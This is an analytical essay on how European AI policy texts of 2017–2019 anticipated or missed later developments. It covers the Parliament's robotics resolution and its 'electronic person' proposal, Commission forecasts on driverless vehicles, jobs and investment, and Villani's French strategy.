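# What European AI policy discussions of the late 2010s anticipated and missed

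## The European AI debate of 2017–2019 and how its foresight can be judged

Between 2017 and 2019, European Union (EU) institutions, several member states and many lawyers and ethicists debated how the law should treat artificial intelligence (AI). They asked who should pay when a self-learning robot hurts someone, whether such a robot could one day be a legal person, who owns the data that machines produce, and whether people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Most were thinking about the next decade or so. Much of that time has passed, and the technology developed in a way few of them had described. The AI that became widely used from late 2022 came as chatbots rather than robots. The papers from 2017–2019 are a fairly complete record of what careful people could and could not foresee.

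### Who spoke, and with what force

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU legislation. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend the draft and pass or reject it. The resulting law is usually a regulation, which applies directly throughout the EU, or a directive, which each member state must turn into national law.

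Very little from 2017–2019 has that force. Parliament spoke mainly through own-initiative resolutions, in which it asks the Commission to propose a law but does not make law itself. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, if a majority of all MEPs backs such a request, the Commission may still refuse but must give its reasons. The Commission issued communications, which set out its plans and are not binding.

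In June 2018 the European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. According to the Commission, the group first wrote ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, then made 33 policy recommendations. It finished in July 2020 with a self-assessment checklist and a paper on three sectors. None of this was binding, but the Commission says the seven requirements guided its later legislative work. A separate expert group on liability and new technologies, made up largely of law professors, examined whether existing rules on damages could cope with AI. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other civil-society organisations, gives non-binding opinions to the other institutions. The French government asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament,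 for a report, and the German government set up a Data Ethics Commission.

The main dates are these:

- **16 February 2017:** Parliament adopted its resolution on civil law rules for robotics.
- **31 May 2017:** The Economic and Social Committee adopted its opinion on AI.
- **March 2018:** Villani delivered his report to the French government.
- **25 April 2018:** The Commission published its AI strategy, two weeks after 24 member states and Norway had agreed to cooperate on AI.
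- **25 May 2018:** The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, began to apply.
- **12 February 2019:** Parliament adopted a second resolution, on industrial policy for AI and robotics.
- **8 April 2019:** The High-Level Expert Group published its ethics guidelines.
- **17 April 2019:** The EU adopted a copyright directive with exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material.
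- **June 2019:** The High-Level Expert Group published its policy recommendations.
- **October 2019:** The German Data Ethics Commission published its opinion.
- **November 2019:** The expert group on liability published its report.

Only two of these entries, the privacy regulation and the copyright directive, concern binding law, and neither is mainly about AI. The first of Parliament's two resolutions, on robotics, shaped much of what followed but passed less easily than the second. Agence Europe's *MEPs want artificial intelligence to be 'made in Europe', 'ethical' and 'human-centred'* reports that 572 MEPs voted for the second resolution's 192 paragraphs and 54 against.

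### The robotics resolution of February 2017

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee opened the file in 2015 and gave it to Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Social Democrat who was not a technologist. She told Weng, in *A European perspective on robot law*, that she had studied classical literature, taught until 1989, and then held several ministerial posts before entering Parliament in 2014. Six other committees gave opinions, and Parltrack, which tracks parliamentary files, lists 926 amendments. The Legal Affairs Committee then approved her draft by 17 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the technology news site Verdict.

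The final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, but soon turns to sales figures for industrial robots. It mainly requests a directive on civil liability, meaning who compensates whom for damage. MEPs thought this was a sensible place to start given the state of the technology. The text also requests a register of advanced robots, consideration of a European agency for robotics and AI, and a charter with codes of conduct for engineers and research ethics committees.

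Sources give different results for the vote. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), which carries Parliament's press release, reports 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, the summary in its own legislative database, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats those numbers. The Polish edition of the sitting's minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), records 396–123–85 for the whole text. The 451–138–20 count comes from a separate vote, requested by the liberal group, on whether to keep the word "strictly" in one recital, a clause in the preamble. That recital notes that makers, operators, owners or users could be "held strictly liable" for what a robot does, meaning liable without proof of fault. The two results are two rows apart in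 the same table, so whoever wrote the summary presumably copied the wrong line.

The difference affects how much consensus one reads into the text. A request under Article 225 needs a majority of all MEPs, which was 376 in a Parliament of 751 seats. The resolution passed that threshold by 20 votes, not the 75 implied by the database's figure.

The closest votes were on individual passages. Paragraph 59(f) asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause, and an amendment to delete it failed by 285 votes to 313. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reports that Delvaux stressed in the previous day's debate that robots are not human beings. MEPs voted 328 to 286 to reject a sentence calling for a broad debate on new models of employment and a possible basic income. In the European Parliament's press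 release, published in Bulgarian as *Роботика* (2017), she blamed a coalition of liberals, Christian Democrats and conservatives for refusing to consider the possible harm to the labour market.

The European Commission did not propose a directive on robots in response to Parliament's recommendations. Its April 2018 strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, mentioned them in half a sentence and promised guidance on the existing product liability rules, under which producers pay for damage from defective products.

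In paragraph 51 of the resolution, MEPs asked for legislation on legal questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years". Counted from the vote, that period ends between February 2027 and February 2032. The earlier date is about two months away, so this is a reasonable time to look back, but a claim about 2032 still has five years to come true. Paragraph 51 sets how far ahead lawmakers should look and makes no prediction itself. The boldest claims in the text have no date, so nobody can show in 2026 that they were wrong. For example, MEPs wrote of electronic persons "in the long run" and of AI that might surpass human intellect "in the long-term".

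The robot industry made a more exact forecast, which can be tested because it has a specific subject and a deadline. In a statement carried by The Robot Report, EUnited Robotics, the European robot makers' association, used the same window of ten to fifteen years. It expected no robots on the market in that time to be so autonomous that nobody could hold the people or companies behind them to account.

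### What the public record held about language models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are examples, and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 AI regulation, has a separate chapter on such models. In 2018, people usually thought of an AI system as having one job. The European Commission explained that a system learns from data and can then help to automate decisions "in the same domain", and gave the example of a program that trains on a network's data to spot attacks on that network. On this view, a regulator who knows a system's job knows roughly what can go wrong.

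Language models separated a system's training from the job it would later do. They learn by predicting words in a large body of text that isn't about any particular task. Three publications show how far this change had gone while Europe was debating AI.

*Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in June 2017, four months after the robotics vote. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow. A transformer takes in all the words of a passage together and learns how strongly each should influence the others, which lets many processors share the work. The researchers tested it mainly on translation, so a lawyer reading the paper that summer would have had no reason to see it as more than a better translation system.

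BERT followed in October 2018, also from Google. Its makers hid words in books and Wikipedia articles and trained a transformer to guess them. They then briefly trained copies of the model for individual tasks, such as answering questions about a text, and set new records on eleven language tests. A developer could now train one expensive model and adapt it cheaply many times. But each use still needed its own adaptation, and BERT looked like a component for specialists.

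On 14 February 2019, two days after Parliament's second resolution, the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), to predict the next word in text from some eight million web pages. With no further training, GPT-2 could attempt to translate, summarise and answer questions, though often poorly. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. However, its invented news stories read well enough that OpenAI held back the full version until November 2019 for fear of misuse.

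It is fair to judge each text only by the evidence available when it was written. In February 2017, MEPs had no public evidence from which they could have predicted ChatGPT. The experts who wrote in spring 2019 had a little, because a published model could already do several tasks it had not been specifically trained for, though it did most of them badly. It was still an open question whether more data and computation would make such a model useful enough to become a product, and many researchers doubted it.

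It did not stay open for long. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, with over a hundred times as many parameters, could pick up new tasks from a few examples, and ChatGPT made a successor available to the public in November 2022. By 2026 companies were selling AI agents, which are built on these models and carry out multi-step tasks, such as sending email or making purchases, with little supervision.

### Four questions for each proposal

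A policy paper makes several claims at once, and some can be wrong while others are right. Parliament expected robots and chatbots came instead, but that alone doesn't show that its other claims were wrong. Four questions help to judge each claim separately.

1. Was the technology forecast right?
2. Was the legal problem real?
3. Did the remedy survive?
4. Was a better answer available at the time?

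A text's forecast can be judged by comparing the systems it assumes with those in wide use by the end of 2026. If the text gives no date for its forecast, only the direction and the kind of technology can be judged. A legal problem counts as real if courts, regulators or legislators have since had to deal with it, whatever technology caused it. A remedy survives if lawmakers enacted it, even under another name. Survival is weak evidence that a remedy is good, because parliaments can drop good ideas for lack of a majority and keep bad ones out of habit.

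Asking whether a better answer was available at the time guards against hindsight. Everyone can now see that language models mattered, but it is fair to criticise people for missing this only if someone had already given the better answer in public, with reasons that a careful reader could have checked. The reasons are necessary because, in a debate with hundreds of participants, somebody will turn out to have been right about almost anything, and choosing that person afterwards would also rely on hindsight.

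A minor passage of the robotics resolution shows how the answers can differ. In paragraph 3, the European Parliament asked for special attention to the emotional bonds that people, above all children, the elderly and people with disabilities, might form with robots. MEPs had physical machines in mind; their definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support". They were mostly wrong about the kind of technology, but the worry was sound. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters through messages alone.

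The remedy survived to some extent. In the charter annexed to the resolution, MEPs told designers to make sure robots are identifiable as robots when dealing with humans, and the AI Act similarly requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. It is doubtful how much this helps with attachment, since Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up.

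A better answer had been in print for four decades. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed statements into questions. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Text alone had been enough to prompt her request. MEPs could have written paragraph 3 about conversation instead of robots without foreseeing language models.

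## The AI that policymakers expected: robots, vehicles, jobs and European industry

MEPs mostly pictured future AI as physical machines. Their 2017 resolution has separate headings for autonomous vehicles, drones, care robots, medical robots and "human repair and enhancement", which covers prostheses and implants. They also considered software, noting that machine learning could discriminate and asking for human checks on automated decisions. But most of their practical requests concern devices, such as tracking for drones, safe testing for medical robots and software updates for implants.

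A year later, the European Commission's April 2018 strategy took a wider view, covering both AI that is purely software, such as voice assistants, search engines and image analysis, and AI inside hardware, such as robots, cars and drones. The Commission added that people were already using AI every day to translate, subtitle videos and block spam. Nearly all of these are still around in 2026, but a single chatbot can now translate a letter, describe a photograph and hold a spoken conversation, which the Commission thought of as tasks for separate tools.

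Officials explained machine learning with the example of a program that learns to recognise planes from thousands of labelled pictures. Language models need no such labels, because the next word of the text serves as the correct answer. The Commission did list "unsupervised machine learning", or learning without labels, among the research it might fund after 2020. It also listed methods for training AI with less data, but the big advances of the next few years came from using far more.

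The Commission also wrote that countless uses "that cannot be imagined today" would emerge over the next decade. They did, and officials left some room for them with a €2.7 billion pilot scheme for breakthrough projects of any kind. The rest of the plan built on what Europe already did well. The strategy's four examples of EU-funded projects were a weeding vehicle, a motorway system that gives drivers safety advice, a robotic prosthesis and robots for car factories.

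### Driverless vehicles

Few of these texts give dates, but the European Commission's *On the road to automated mobility* (2018), published three weeks after the AI strategy, gives several. The Commission expected the first vehicles that drive themselves under specific conditions to be on sale by 2020, and thought such vehicles could be "commonplace by 2030". Both forecasts depended on the right rules being in place.

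The industry sorts automation into levels. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in some situations, such as a motorway traffic jam, and alerts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. At level 4 it needs no help within a defined area or set of conditions. Level 2 cars were already on the market in 2018, so the forecasts concern levels 3 and 4.

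| What the Commission expected in May 2018 | By | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that drive themselves in some motorway situations | 2020 | Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022, at first only for slow traffic |
| Lorries that follow each other closely in automated convoys | 2020 | Daimler, a leading lorry maker, gave up on the idea in 2019 because it saw no business case |
| Cars that park themselves | 2020 | In 2022 the German regulator allowed this without a driver at one airport car park in Stuttgart |
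| Slow shuttles on short urban routes, probably with supervision | 2020 | Many cities ran pilots, usually with an attendant on board |
| Self-driving vehicles commonplace | 2030 | Still open |

Driverless taxis show how far Europe fell behind. By June 2026 they were booming in the United States and China, while companies were only starting trials in several European capitals, according to an AFP story in Tuoi Tre News, *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026). Digital Journal's version of the story, *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026), describes the trials as "seven years behind schedule". In August, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was preparing to follow Uber into Munich, according to Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026).

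The 2020 date was a better forecast for the technology than for Europe. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, so a vehicle was "driving itself under specific conditions" commercially in the year the Commission had named. The EU adopted its own rules for approving fully driverless vehicles only in August 2022, and they limited each type to small series. The Commission's condition about rules was therefore not met in time, and the Commission itself had to draft them. MEPs had rightly written in 2017 that the car industry was in "most urgent need" of common rules. But law does not explain the whole delay. Industriemagazin's *Fahrerlose Robotaxis* also mentions Europe's narrow old streets, along with strict rules and unresolved questions of liability.

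Some numbers in the vehicle strategy are too vague to test. In a footnote, officials cited the Boston Consulting Group for the claim that automated vehicles would make up 20% of global sales in 2025. This may well have come true if level 2 cars count as automated, but it was far too high if only cars that let the driver look away count. The forecast of more than €620 billion in revenue for the car industry by 2025 is vague too, because it covers "automated and connected" vehicles and almost any new car connects to the internet.

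Some forecasts were more cautious. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median estimate of 2027 for when machines would drive lorries better than people. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions that put most driverless services years later than carmakers were promising. He argued that a successful demonstration is little evidence that a vehicle can handle the unusual situations a commercial service faces every day.

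Deployment has recently sped up. Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) describes a wave of approvals across the EU by September, covering Tesla's driver-assistance software and driverless lorries running between the supermarket chain Lidl's warehouses. Self-driving vehicles may be a normal sight in a few dozen European cities by 2030, but they seem unlikely to be commonplace across the EU by then.

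### Care robots, drones and implants

MEPs linked care robots to ageing and correctly expected more than 20% of Europeans to be 65 or older by 2025. The EU figure was already 21.6% at the start of 2024. MEPs were too optimistic in writing that care robots had become cheaper and more "mainstream", with "broader consumer acceptance". Robots remain rare in European care homes, and Japan, which spent more on them than any European country, had disappointing results. The anthropologist James Wright, who did fieldwork in a Japanese nursing home for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), found that a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a humanoid robot tended to create extra work for staff, who gradually stopped using them.

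MEPs were more careful about what care robots should do. They thought that replacing people with robots could "dehumanise" care, that robots might still take over routine tasks, and that human carers would remain necessary. Nothing since then contradicts this, but the use of care robots has provided little test of it. On medical robots, MEPs noticed a growing trend towards "self-diagnosis using a mobile robot" and wanted doctors to be trained to deal with it. Patients now arrive with diagnoses from chatbots rather than mobile robots.

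Drones spread quickly. MEPs had asked the Commission to examine compulsory tracking and identification, and since January 2024 EU rules have required many drones to broadcast their identity in flight. The most important use of drones turned out to be in the war in Ukraine, which was outside the scope of their resolution on civil law.

The passage on implants has proved the most accurate, although few people noticed it at the time. MEPs pointed out that someone with an advanced implant depends on the company that made it for software updates and repairs. They recommended independent bodies that could take over this work if the company stopped, and suggested requiring manufacturers to give these bodies their designs and source code. The American company Second Sight stopped making its retinal implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. More than 350 blind people around the world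 had the device and could no longer count on anyone to repair it. The EU has not adopted the MEPs' recommendations as a general rule.

### Jobs

In recital J, MEPs wrote that lower-skilled jobs in labour-intensive sectors were "likely to be more vulnerable to automation". They hoped that automation would free people from monotonous manual work for more creative tasks. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission likewise wrote, citing an OECD study, that computers had so far mainly automated middle-skilled jobs but AI might have a larger effect on lower-skilled ones. It advised Europeans to learn skills that no machine could replace, such as critical thinking, creativity and management. In France, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018) similarly listed creativity, manual dexterity and problem-solving as "truly human capabilities".

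Of these skills, manual dexterity has proved the hardest to automate. Language models write, program and solve problems well enough to do part of many office jobs, but people still do manual work such as cleaning. Economists estimate a job's "exposure" to AI by asking how many of its tasks a language model could do or speed up. Software developers and customer service agents rank high on these measures and cleaners and roofers rank low, which is nearly the opposite of what recital J led readers to expect.

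It is harder to say whether exposure to AI has led to job losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but it did not find a general loss of jobs. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could not detect a fall in total headcount. Both results suggest that employers have mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissed existing staff.

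By contrast, a Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young people in Canada were finding fewer jobs even in occupations with little exposure to AI. Any general slowdown hits new entrants first, so a fall in youth hiring is by itself weak evidence that AI is the cause. The American and French results are stronger evidence because they compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones, but other factors could hurt exposed jobs more, such as technology companies shrinking after the hiring boom of 2021.

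The texts were wrong about which kinds of work AI would affect first, and it is still uncertain how much work it has taken away. Treating AI and robots as the same thing was also a mistake. Robots and earlier software did replace routine work, and forecasters extended that pattern to AI. In November 2019 the Stanford economist Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, and found that highly skilled work was the most exposed to AI, though not to robots. His findings came too late for the resolution or the strategy, but the roboticist Hans Moravec had already pointed out in 1988 that it is easier to make computers pass intelligence tests than to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old.

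MEPs also repeated a Commission forecast that Europe could lack up to 825,000 computing professionals by 2020, and called for more young women to choose digital careers. A student who took that advice in 2017 probably did well from it, but one who started a computing degree in 2022 was training for one of the occupations most exposed to AI. MEPs' request in paragraph 43 that the Commission track more closely which fields were gaining and losing jobs has held up better. The American, French and Canadian studies disagree, which shows how much depends on such data.

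### The €20 billion target

The Commission based its concern about investment on a McKinsey estimate that private investors put €2.4–3.2 billion into AI in Europe in 2016, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. Investment in North America was therefore roughly four to eight times as high as in Europe.

The Commission responded by setting a target of at least €20 billion in public and private spending on AI research and development for 2018–2020, and more than €20 billion every year for the following decade. It estimated that companies and governments in the EU had spent €4–5 billion in 2017. The EU's own research budget would supply about €1.5 billion in the first three years, and member states and companies would have to provide the rest.

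On paper, the EU easily beat the first target. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimated that the EU invested €12.7–16 billion in 2020 alone. Their estimated growth rates imply a total of roughly €31–37 billion over the three years.

However, they counted much more than research and development. About a third of their total for 2020 is "skills", which includes the pay of computing specialists, and 30% is research and development. Most of the rest is software, data and equipment. At their upper estimate, research and development comes to about €4.8 billion, which is within the range the Commission had given for 2017. Research spending may still have grown, because the methods differ and the later figures leave out the United Kingdom, which left the EU in January 2020. But nobody can say whether the EU met the target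 as the Commission first set it.

The estimates also changed between editions. An earlier edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch*, put 2019 investment at €7.9–9 billion, and the trade site AI Business reported that the EU was "set to smash" its target. The later edition implies €10.6–12.5 billion for the same year.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, was less impressed. In May 2024 it found that the gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. It called the EU's targets vague and outdated, and said it was unclear how much each member state should contribute. The Commission had increased its own research spending without attracting much more private money. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors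 find*, the Commission almost reached its €1.5 billion target for 2018–2020 but fell €600 million short of the €2 billion planned for 2021–22 because the EU adopted its next research programme late.

Both findings can be true, since a region can hit a target in euros while its competitors pull further ahead. The Commission had identified a gap with North America, but it set a target that compared Europe only with its own past. Generative AI then changed the scale of spending. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute. That is more than ten times the yearly amount the Commission had hoped European companies and governments would spend together. In generative AI, American investment was well above that of China and Europe combined. Stanford HAI also reports that European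 governments, including the British, signed AI contracts worth only about $3.7 billion in total from 2013 to 2024.

### Robot makers and "solutions developed elsewhere"

The Commission counted robotics among Europe's main assets. Europe made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots, and the strategy named KUKA, ABB and Comau among the largest producers of industrial robots. The EU had set aside up to €700 million for a 2014–2020 robotics partnership, and industry had promised another €2.1 billion.

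The production figures were accurate, but ownership was already moving abroad. The Chinese appliance maker Midea had taken over Germany's KUKA by early 2017, more than a year before the strategy appeared. An American private equity firm agreed to buy a majority of Italy's Comau in 2024. ABB, which is based in Switzerland, outside the EU, agreed in October 2025 to sell its robotics business to SoftBank of Japan. The companies' engineers and factories stayed in Europe, so it still has much of the expertise. But China is now by far the largest market, and installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

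Expertise in robots did not help Europe much when language models arrived. Building a leading model takes huge amounts of text, thousands of specialised chips and investors willing to lose billions, and knowing how to make robots provides none of these. A more useful European asset was the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Europe's focus on robotics could still prove useful if developers manage to put general-purpose models into robots, as many companies are now trying to do, because its factories would be good places to test them.

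The Commission's warning proved more accurate than its list of strengths. Officials wrote that without more investment, the EU risked a brain drain and "being a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere". This has largely happened. American and Chinese models have repeatedly traded the lead, according to The Next Web (2026), and the chatbots and AI agents that most Europeans use are American. But Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) calls the French company Mistral's models a competitive alternative, and reports that private investors put more money into AI in the EU than in China.

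Promoting adoption did not address the warning about dependence on foreign suppliers very well. The Commission wanted a "vast majority" of European companies to adopt AI, and the EU later set a goal of 75% by 2030. A company can count toward that goal by subscribing to an American chatbot. Adoption may well be worthwhile in itself, since a bakery has no reason to train its own model, but it does nothing to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The European Court of Auditors found that EU-funded facilities that might have helped European developers, including testing sites and a shared online platform for AI tools, were slow to start.

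### Villani's plan for France

In his strategy for the French prime minister, Villani was blunter than the Commission about dependence. He wrote that France and Europe could already be regarded as "cybercolonies" in many respects, and that researchers were leaving public laboratories every week for private and often foreign companies. But he advised against trying to create a "European Google". He wanted the state to concentrate on health, the environment, transport and defence, where it was already a major customer or regulator and France had particular strengths.

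Villani's definition of AI was broader than his industrial plan. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a short explainer from his mission, describes AI as "more of an ambition" to understand human thought by imitating it. Villani also included "understanding natural language" among the successes that AI research had already achieved. Yet a company that sells one language model to hospitals, banks and armies does not belong to any of his four sectors. Choosing sectors made sense if useful AI would come from specialised data, such as medical records, but less sense once a model trained on general text could do much of the work in all of them.

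Some of his other proposals didn't depend on guessing the right sector. He noticed that French employers pay for training in proportion to their payroll, so a company with few employees can transform an industry while contributing almost nothing to retraining the affected workers. His example was software for self-driving cars, but the point applies even more to companies that sell language models. He also wanted to double the starting salaries of young researchers and build a supercomputer for AI research.

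France did build the supercomputer, Jean Zay, which went into service near Paris in 2019. In 2022 an international group of about a thousand researchers used it to train BLOOM, an openly available language model about the size of GPT-3. BLOOM never became a popular product, but it gave public researchers experience of training a large model. Mistral, France's best-known AI company, was founded in 2023 by three people who had worked at Google's DeepMind and at Meta, foreign companies that Villani had blamed for drawing researchers away from French laboratories.

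## The proposal to make robots electronic persons

The best-known idea in the 2017 resolution was the "electronic person", a robot that would itself be responsible for the damage it causes.

In law, a person is anyone or anything that can have rights and duties, such as owning property, signing contracts and answering lawsuits. Humans are natural persons. Companies are legal persons because lawmakers found that useful, and in March 2017 New Zealand's parliament gave a similar status to the Whanganui River. The status does not depend on having a mind, since companies have it and feel nothing, while dogs presumably feel but are legally property. So whether a robot should be a legal person is a separate question from whether it could suffer or deserve moral consideration. MEPs were mainly asking who should pay for accidents, but much of the public argument was about the moral question.

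### From Delvaux's draft to paragraph 59(f)

The Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015, and Delvaux presented her draft on 31 May 2016. The German engineering association VDMA called the proposals too complicated and too early, Fortune (2016) reported that June. The draft was bolder than the text that MEPs eventually adopted. In the version published by the European Parliament, Delvaux called it "more and more urgent" to decide whether robots should have a legal status. That passage is not in the version the committee approved in January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Other changes between the draft and the final text also weakened the idea.

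| | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | Would have "specific rights and obligations" | Would have to make good any damage, and only "in the long run"; no mention of rights |
| Income of the compensation fund | Could include investments, donations and payments to robots for their services | No mention of these |
| As a robot becomes more autonomous | The responsibility of other parties falls | The responsibility of its trainer rises |
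| Who is responsible at present | No statement | "a human and not a robot" |

The change on autonomy matters most. In Delvaux's version, humans became less responsible as the robot learned more, so something else, such as an electronic person, had to take on the rest of the responsibility. MEPs moved that responsibility to the trainer instead, which left much less for an electronic person to do.

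MEPs kept the electronic persons proposal anyway, as the last of six options in paragraph 59 of their resolution. The others concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a register. MEPs asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" all six when it assessed a future law. The annex, which lists what the law should contain, includes a register, compulsory insurance and a fund, but not electronic persons. News reports gave many readers a different impression. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) described "plans to grant robots legal status", and Gizmodo Australia described "a proposed EU law".

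### How an electronic person would have paid

MEPs argued for new rules in recitals AB to AF of the resolution. Under the existing rules, a victim could get compensation if a human, such as the maker, owner or user, could have foreseen and prevented the robot's harmful behaviour. But a robot that learns from its own experience may do something that none of these people could have foreseen, leaving the victim with nobody to blame. Product liability might not help either, because the robot may have had no defect when it left the factory and learned the dangerous behaviour later. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

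Companies were a model for closing the gap. A large company can cause harm through the combined actions of many employees, none of whom did anything clearly wrong. The victim can still sue the company, which pays from its own assets. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and this limited liability is a large part of why people invest in risky businesses. An electronic person would pay in much the same way, from a fund instead of share capital.

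Suppose a delivery robot swerves unexpectedly, breaks a shop window and injures a pedestrian. Its manufacturer and owner have both paid into a compensation fund. The shopkeeper looks up the robot's registration number in an EU register, finds out which fund covers the robot and claims the cost of the window. Delvaux's draft limited claims for property damage to the amount in the fund, but it did not limit claims for injury, so the people responsible for the robot would presumably still have had to pay for the most serious accidents. MEPs left open whether there should be one fund for all robots or one for each category.

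Insurance and compensation funds don't require the robot to be a person. Funds already compensate the victims of uninsured drivers without treating cars as persons, and MEPs themselves made the comparison with motor insurance in paragraph 58. Legal status would have mattered if robots were to keep their own earnings or be parties to contracts. The draft allowed for earnings, but MEPs removed them. The cut left an incomplete sentence in paragraph 59(b), where a fund would "not only" guarantee compensation, with no "but also" following.

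### The objections, and what defenders could reply

Parliament received a strong objection to the idea before the vote. Its Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned a study, *European civil law rules in robotics*, from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, who advised against the idea in October 2016. In a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, she warns that an electronic person would risk "tearing down the boundaries between man and machine".

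After the vote, Nevejans took her case to the public with an open letter. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she explained that the Commission was drafting its AI strategy and might include legal personality for robots. According to RENFORCE Blog (2018), the letter originated in March 2018, while TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) says it is dated 5 April. It had 156 signatories from 14 countries, including the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila, and 220 by the time UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* printed a translation.

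The signatories first argued that MEPs had overestimated even the most advanced robots, under the influence of science fiction and a few sensational press announcements, and had wrongly assumed that victims could never prove who was liable. They were right about the robots of 2018. A defender of the proposal could answer that even a provable claim may be too expensive to bring, since the victim may have to pay experts to reconstruct what a machine learned and when. But legislators could address this by making it easier to sue the manufacturer, without creating a new kind of person.

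They then went through three existing legal models and rejected each of them:

- **A natural person.** A robot with this status would have human rights, such as dignity and pay, which would conflict with the rights of humans.
- **A company.** A company has people behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
- **A trust.** This is an arrangement in which someone manages property for another's benefit. It would still need a human trustee, so it wouldn't solve the problem of liability.

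The argument about human rights is the weakest. James Hughes, a sociologist quoted by Gizmodo Australia, called it circular. MEPs had not asked for human rights for robots, and legal personality can come in parts. *Legal personhood for models*, a forum post about work by the legal scholars Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor, describes legal personality as a "bundle" of rights and duties. A legislator could give a robot only the duty to pay compensation, just as companies can own land but cannot vote.

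The point about companies is stronger. The people in a company do more than represent it. They decide what it does, and they can lose their jobs or go to prison, so they have reasons to be careful. A defender could say that the law needs only a fund and someone to answer letters from the court, and that a registered fund could provide both, but a robot with such a fund would still have nobody with those reasons to be careful.

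The European Economic and Social Committee had made a related argument a year earlier. Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) announced that members would express conflicting views, especially on legal personality, in the debate of 31 May 2017, but they adopted the opinion, drafted by Catelijne Muller of the Netherlands, by 159 votes to three with 14 abstentions (European Economic and Social Committee, *Sztuczna inteligencja*, 2017, Polish edition). Members were concerned about moral hazard, because a maker has less reason to make a robot safe if the robot pays for the damage. The Committee repeated this concern in a position paper (European Economic and Social Committee, 2019), writing that legal personality would hollow out the preventive effect of liability law.

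Defenders could reply that the maker still pays, but in advance, through contributions to the fund. If the fund charged more for robots that cause more accidents, makers would have a reason to improve them. That depends on setting the contributions well. A one-off fee when the robot goes on the market, which MEPs listed as one possibility, could not rise later if the robot proved dangerous.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the most detailed case against the proposal in 2017. They agreed that lawmakers could make a robot a legal person, since legal personality is a useful fiction, but doubted that anyone could then hold the robot to account. People might give robots the riskiest tasks so that victims would have a claim only against a machine. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay, but they rarely do, and if nobody controls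 the robot any more, there is no owner to pursue. The robot's money can run out, and other deterrents, such as prison or shame, have no effect on it.

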